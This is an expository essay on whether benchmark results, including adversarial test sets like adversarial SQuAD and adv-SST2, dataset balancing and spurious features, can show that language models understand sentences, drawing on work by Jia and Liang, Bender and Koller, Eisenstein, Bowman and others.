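In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) proposed one of the first adversarial tests of this kind, to reward systems with "real language understanding abilities". They used SQuAD, in which a system answers questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia, and added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean" when the added sentence gave Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across 16 published systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4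 out of 100.

### Why a failure may not show a lack of understanding

People make mistakes on harmless variants too. When Jia and Liang gave their items to crowdworkers, the crowdworkers' score fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Taken literally, the first premise would imply that many of these people don't understand English paragraphs.

Most of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted the worst answer among up to five altered versions of each item. If a group of workers has a 92.6% chance of answering any one version correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only 68% of the time, even if the added sentences have no effect. With a single added sentence, picked at random, the human score was 89.2. The premise is more plausible as the claim that someone who understands a sentence answers its harmless variants about as reliably as the original.

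A model that fails on a typo such as "bybble" may not have recognized the word, and recognizing a word is a separate skill from understanding the sentence around it. A person who mishears a word on a bad phone line may also give a wrong answer and still understand English. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend measuring side skills like this separately. A researcher could first ask the model to correct the spelling. If it can restore "bubble" but still misjudges the review, failure to recognize the word is no longer a good explanation for the error.

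The second premise fails when the model's answer is defensible and the official label isn't, as with the review that only mentions "raunchy college humor". Bowman (2021) gives an extreme case in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Many disagreements between annotators are matters of judgment, so even a perfectly careful reader will sometimes differ from the majority. That reader would score 0% on a test set made up of only those items. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected sets are meaningless as measures of capability.

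A low score on an adversarial test set is meaningless for the model whose errors determined which items were selected, and for close relatives of that model. It does seem to mean something for a model very different from the ones attacked. GPT-4's errors on AdvGLUE, for example, can't all be a product of the selection, since nobody chose the items to fool GPT-4.

A model that gets a well-labeled item wrong may still have the ability to answer it correctly. It may be able to read the whole sentence but follow a cue instead. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe something like this in Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network tracks the board internally but seems to rely on it less in the last few moves of a game. The researchers who discovered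 this suggest that simpler rules are enough once few moves remain. Someone who tested the network only on endgames might conclude that it had never learned to track the board.

Prompting experiments support the same conclusion. A single solved example greatly improved the HANS scores of the Llama and Mistral models that Madaan and colleagues tested. One example can hardly have taught the models what a passive sentence means, so it probably just made the task clear. To show that a model lacks an ability, researchers therefore have to try several prompts, provide solved examples, and let the model reason before it answers. Still, an ability that the model doesn't use is of little value to someone who relies on its answers.

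### Why a success may not show understanding

A high score is evidence of understanding only if a model without understanding would fail. One way to ensure this is to balance the test set so that no shortcut works. For example, Gardner and colleagues' strict standard requires every word to appear equally often with each label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show with a tiny dataset why this isn't enough. It has four training texts and two test texts. The last column, added here for illustration, gives the answers of a model that has simply memorized which label goes with each pair of neighboring words:

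| Text | Used for | Right label | Word-pair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | training | positive | positive |
| very bad | training | negative | negative |
| not good | training | negative | negative |
| not bad | training | positive | positive |
| not very good | testing | negative | positive |
| good | testing | positive | a guess |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label in training, so no single word predicts the label. The word-pair model and a model that uses the words' meanings both label all four training texts correctly, so only a test on new combinations, such as "not very good", can distinguish them.

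Balancing word pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from this dataset, because each pair is an entire text. Each of the four texts would need a second copy with the opposite label, so "not bad" would appear once as positive and once as negative. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the same argument for any dataset. If the longest text has n words and every combination of up to n words is equally common with each label, then the complete texts no longer predict their labels either.

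Less extreme balancing could still be useful. Real reviews are longer than two words, so a dataset balanced for word pairs could still have its meaning in longer combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balancing removes all spurious correlations while keeping enough to learn from. But their example shows that balancing single words doesn't guarantee that a model without understanding will fail.

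Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe how researchers filtered several datasets to remove easy items, and how new models then solved the filtered versions within a year or two. The best score on HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, rose from 47% to 93%, and on the similar WinoGrande from 79% to 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky think that larger models found subtler correlations. The scores could also have risen because the models got better at common sense, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

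Their last objection is that some of these correlations are part of understanding language. If someone asks who the president of the United States is, the sensible answer is the current president, unless the conversation is about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Speakers leave most of the context unsaid, so listeners need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. Perfectly balanced data would prevent a model from learning these defaults. A reader who takes "terrific" as praise is also using a default, which is a mistake only when the rest of the sentence overrides it.

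Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, attack the premise from another side. They ask why a short exam works for people. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid examples, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a good exam for people if, for every interpretation f that a person might have:

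if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all haikus wrong in the same way, so an exam with one or two questions is enough to expose the mistake. A model may misunderstand haikus in a way no person would, and it could then still pass the exam. The exam is a safe test for models only if every misunderstanding a model can have is one a person could also have.

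adv-SST2 includes the hand-written sentence "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was ...". A person who labels it correctly almost certainly understands "used to", but a model could get it right with a rule that no person would follow, such as taking the sentiment of whatever comes before "but I used to".

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. They misclassified roughly 27% of examples, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because it uses a scale where guessing counts as 100%.

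These results are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to what those models could do. They are weaker evidence that the models failed in ways people don't, because many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Which cues a model should ignore

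Both inferences use the idea of a shortcut, but researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. For example, "not" in an inference pair and a director's name in a film review can each be associated with a label. Both associations are spurious under Gardner and colleagues' standard, because no single word should reveal the answer.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this standard mixes up two properties. A word is informative if it helps predict the label. The label is invariant to the word if changing the word doesn't change the label. Eisenstein separates them with a toy model of restaurant reviews, in which every sentence has a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was not too greasy." The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

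Suppose the reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. In the model, a number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this tendency, and

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

If α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. A classifier should ignore the word because other reviewers may prefer sushi. α would then be negative, and treating "pizza" as a sign of positive sentiment would lead to errors.

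The adjectives, by contrast, can violate Gardner and colleagues' standard even when nobody has introduced a bias. Suppose reviewers negate one sentence in ten, whether they are praising or complaining. Then 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and the rest say that something was not delicious. For every word to be uninformative, half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones would have to contain a negation, which is far from true of real reviews. Even in such a balanced dataset, removing "not" from a sentence would still reverse its sentiment.

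A classifier therefore shouldn't ignore a word just because it is informative, and a word can matter without being informative. Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful. For instance, they know that swapping actors' names shouldn't change a review's sentiment, even if some actors mostly appear in good films.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this into two measurable quantities:

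necessity = P(the label changes if we replace the feature | the example has the feature and the label)

sufficiency = P(the label appears if we insert the feature | the example has neither)

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Replacing "Spielberg" in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive, and adding the name to a negative review doesn't make it positive. "Not" is often necessary without being sufficient. In one MNLI-style pair, the premise says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but a reader couldn't tell that if "not" were hidden. Yet inserting "not" into an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction.

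Both quantities are averages, and individual sentences can differ. A film's title is normally irrelevant, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". By the strictest reading of their definition, Joshi and colleagues admit, every feature is spurious, since some context can always override it. On that point they end up close to Gardner and colleagues. The difference is in what they want a model to do:

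| | A director's name in a review | "Not" in an inference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues: is a link with one label spurious? | yes | yes |
| Eisenstein: does changing the word change the label? | no | often |
| Joshi and colleagues: necessary or sufficient? | neither | often necessary, not sufficient |
| What the model should do | ignore it | use it together with the other words |
| A suitable test | swap the name; the answer should stay the same | keep "not" and change other words; the answer should follow the new meaning |

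The last row affects what we can infer from a model's failure. A model that changes its answer when a researcher swaps one director for another is using a shortcut, but a model that changes its answer when a researcher deletes "not" may be responding correctly. UNMASK avoids this problem by rewriting examples to remove the negation while keeping the correct answer the same.

The test for "not" is harder to interpret, because a model might fail either because it relies too much on "not" or because it can't handle the changed words. HANS has the same problem. The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features also matters for remedies. Deleting an irrelevant feature from a model's internal representations does no harm, but deleting a necessary one made models significantly worse at the task in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

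### Disagreement about understanding itself

So far, "understanding" has meant roughly the ability to respond to what a sentence says. Some researchers think that understanding requires something more, and that no score on a text-only test could establish it.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. These intents concern something outside language. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form, and argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning from that data, however much of it there is, because it contains only one side of the relation.

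Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to two English speakers. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. Small talk goes well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can respond acceptably with general praise. But when she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no idea what she is talking about.

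Bender and Koller cite HANS and the results of Niven and Kao as evidence that high scores can come from patterns in the data. Their main argument doesn't depend on scores, and it exempts systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, because those datasets specify relations of meaning between texts. They also grant that inference data, in which people have marked pairs as entailments, might provide a signal beyond form. So the argument doesn't show that a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI has learned nothing about meaning. It also doesn't directly cover models that learn from images as well as text, which the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes among today's language models.

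It's also unclear what the argument predicts. Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test, as the octopus does. Yet they accept that if such a system learned to translate accurately, this would show that translation doesn't require understanding. They could give the same reply for every task, so no success could count against their view. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) similarly notes that, on Bender and Koller's account, systems that deal only with form fail to understand by definition.

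One reply is that meaning needs less contact with the world than they suppose. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. If that is right, researchers can't tell whether a model has concepts from its training data and objective alone, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning is only reference, the link between a word and a thing, then models trained on text lack it unless they acquire the link indirectly. The philosopher Gottlob Frege also recognized "sense", the way an expression presents its object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, and a text-only model might well capture that difference.

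Beckmann and Queloz replace the yes-or-no question of whether models understand with three levels of understanding. At the first level, a model connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. At the second level, a model keeps track of facts, as Othello-GPT does with the board. At the third, it finds a principle that connects many facts.

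Their example of a principle is a small network that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, like the hours on a clock. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on new sums too, and the researchers found that it was adding the numbers as rotations around a circle. Its accuracy on the training sums was about 100% both before and after this change, so the switch to a better method didn't show in those scores.

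On this view, a single model can combine shallow rules with deeper mechanisms, and its score on adv-MNLI reflects whichever of them handled each item. That fits the mixed results on word cues better than the idea that models rely only on shallow rules or only on deeper mechanisms. But much of the clearest evidence comes from very small networks in closed worlds, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge. Finding a feature that represents a bridge also doesn't show how a model handles "not" or "used to".

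### What benchmarks validly measure

Recent work often discusses construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

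They use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". A similar distinction applies to adv-SST2, which Wang and colleagues built to measure robustness to particular alterations. Sound labels and suitable items are enough to support a claim about robustness, but a claim about understanding also requires the further premises discussed above.

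One suggestion is to combine many tests, since each has different flaws. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares statistical methods for estimating a few underlying abilities from many scores. Methods borrowed from psychology tend to find one dominant "ability" that is mostly a stand-in for the model's size. Methods based on size ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two by assuming that size affects abilities and that abilities affect scores, with some error. The combined method predicted scores on left-out tasks better.

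Combining tests removes only the flaws that differ between them, though. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, MNLI and ANLI, and all three sets contain clues to the label in the hypothesis alone. Averaging the three scores would keep any advantage a model gets from habits the writers share. A better estimate of an underlying ability also doesn't show what that ability is, because a general ability to find shortcuts would raise many scores at once.

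Misreadings can also make current systems seem less capable than they are, and Bowman calls such claims "underclaiming." One common form is to cite an old model's failure as if it applied to new ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang tested systems on paragraphs with added sentences. The system with the best ordinary score got 39 on these paragraphs, while BERT later scored 64 and XLNet, from 2019, scored 69. Bowman also looked at ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

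This warning applies to much of the evidence about word cues and adversarial sentences, which comes from BERT, RoBERTa and their contemporaries. Their failures show that a model can get a high validation score while using shortcuts, but not that a model released in 2026 uses the same ones. Bowman worries that exaggerated pessimism makes researchers lose credibility with people who can see that a system works, and leaves society less prepared for more capable systems.

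### Evidence that would strengthen either inference

Since the premises only mostly hold, test results are best treated as evidence of varying strength. Suppose that 90% of models that understand the sentences would pass a certain test, and that 50% of models relying on shortcuts would pass it too. A pass then multiplies the odds in favor of understanding by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a failure divides them by 0.5/0.1, or 5. If strange spellings and doubtful labels lower the 90% to 60%, both results become weak evidence, because a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and a failure divides them by only 1.25.

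Scoring related edits together, as contrast sets do, makes a test harder without making its sentences stranger. A group might contain the *Roger Dodger* sentence, a version with a web address, one with a synonym for "compelling", and one with "least" in place of "most". The model gets credit only if all four answers are right. Random guessing would earn credit for about one group in 16, and always giving the same answer would earn none. A model that is 90% accurate on each kind of version could get anywhere from 60% to 90% of the groups right, depending on how much its errors overlap within groups. Having people answer the same groups would provide a realistic standard for comparison.

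Testing several unrelated cues gives more evidence than testing one cue repeatedly. With the figures above, passing four independent tests would multiply the odds by about 10.5, but if one shortcut is enough to pass all four, the four passes provide little more evidence than one. A convincing set of tests for inference would therefore cover word overlap, negation, length and the wording of the hypothesis, with several kinds of sentence for each. Failures are also more informative if they follow a pattern. A model that fails whenever overlap is misleading, and rarely otherwise, probably depends on overlap.

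A high score is better evidence of understanding when the test items are new, because the model can't have memorized the answers. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private for this reason, and Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Bender and Koller warn that if a model matches the official labels more often than people agree with each other, the dataset probably contains patterns unrelated to meaning. Memorizing the labels would also produce this level of agreement.

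Interventions can test the explanation for a score directly. Researchers can change one cue in the input, hold the others as steady as possible, and check whether the model's answer still fits the meaning. They can also intervene inside the model. Researchers studying Othello-GPT first trained a simple classifier to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. This showed that the activity contained the information, but not that the network used it. They then altered the internal record of a disc, and the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

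A comparable experiment for sentiment would look for an internal feature that represents negation. Switching it off while the model reads "The film is not good" should make the answer positive. Switching it off should not change the answer for "The film is not only good but brilliant", where "not" doesn't negate the praise. If the feature instead pushed every answer toward "negative", that would be evidence of a shortcut.

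The size of an intervention also affects what it can show. Researchers made Claude 3 Sonnet claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge by setting the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. This shows that the feature can control the model's answers, but changes within the normal range would be better evidence of how the model processes an ordinary sentence.
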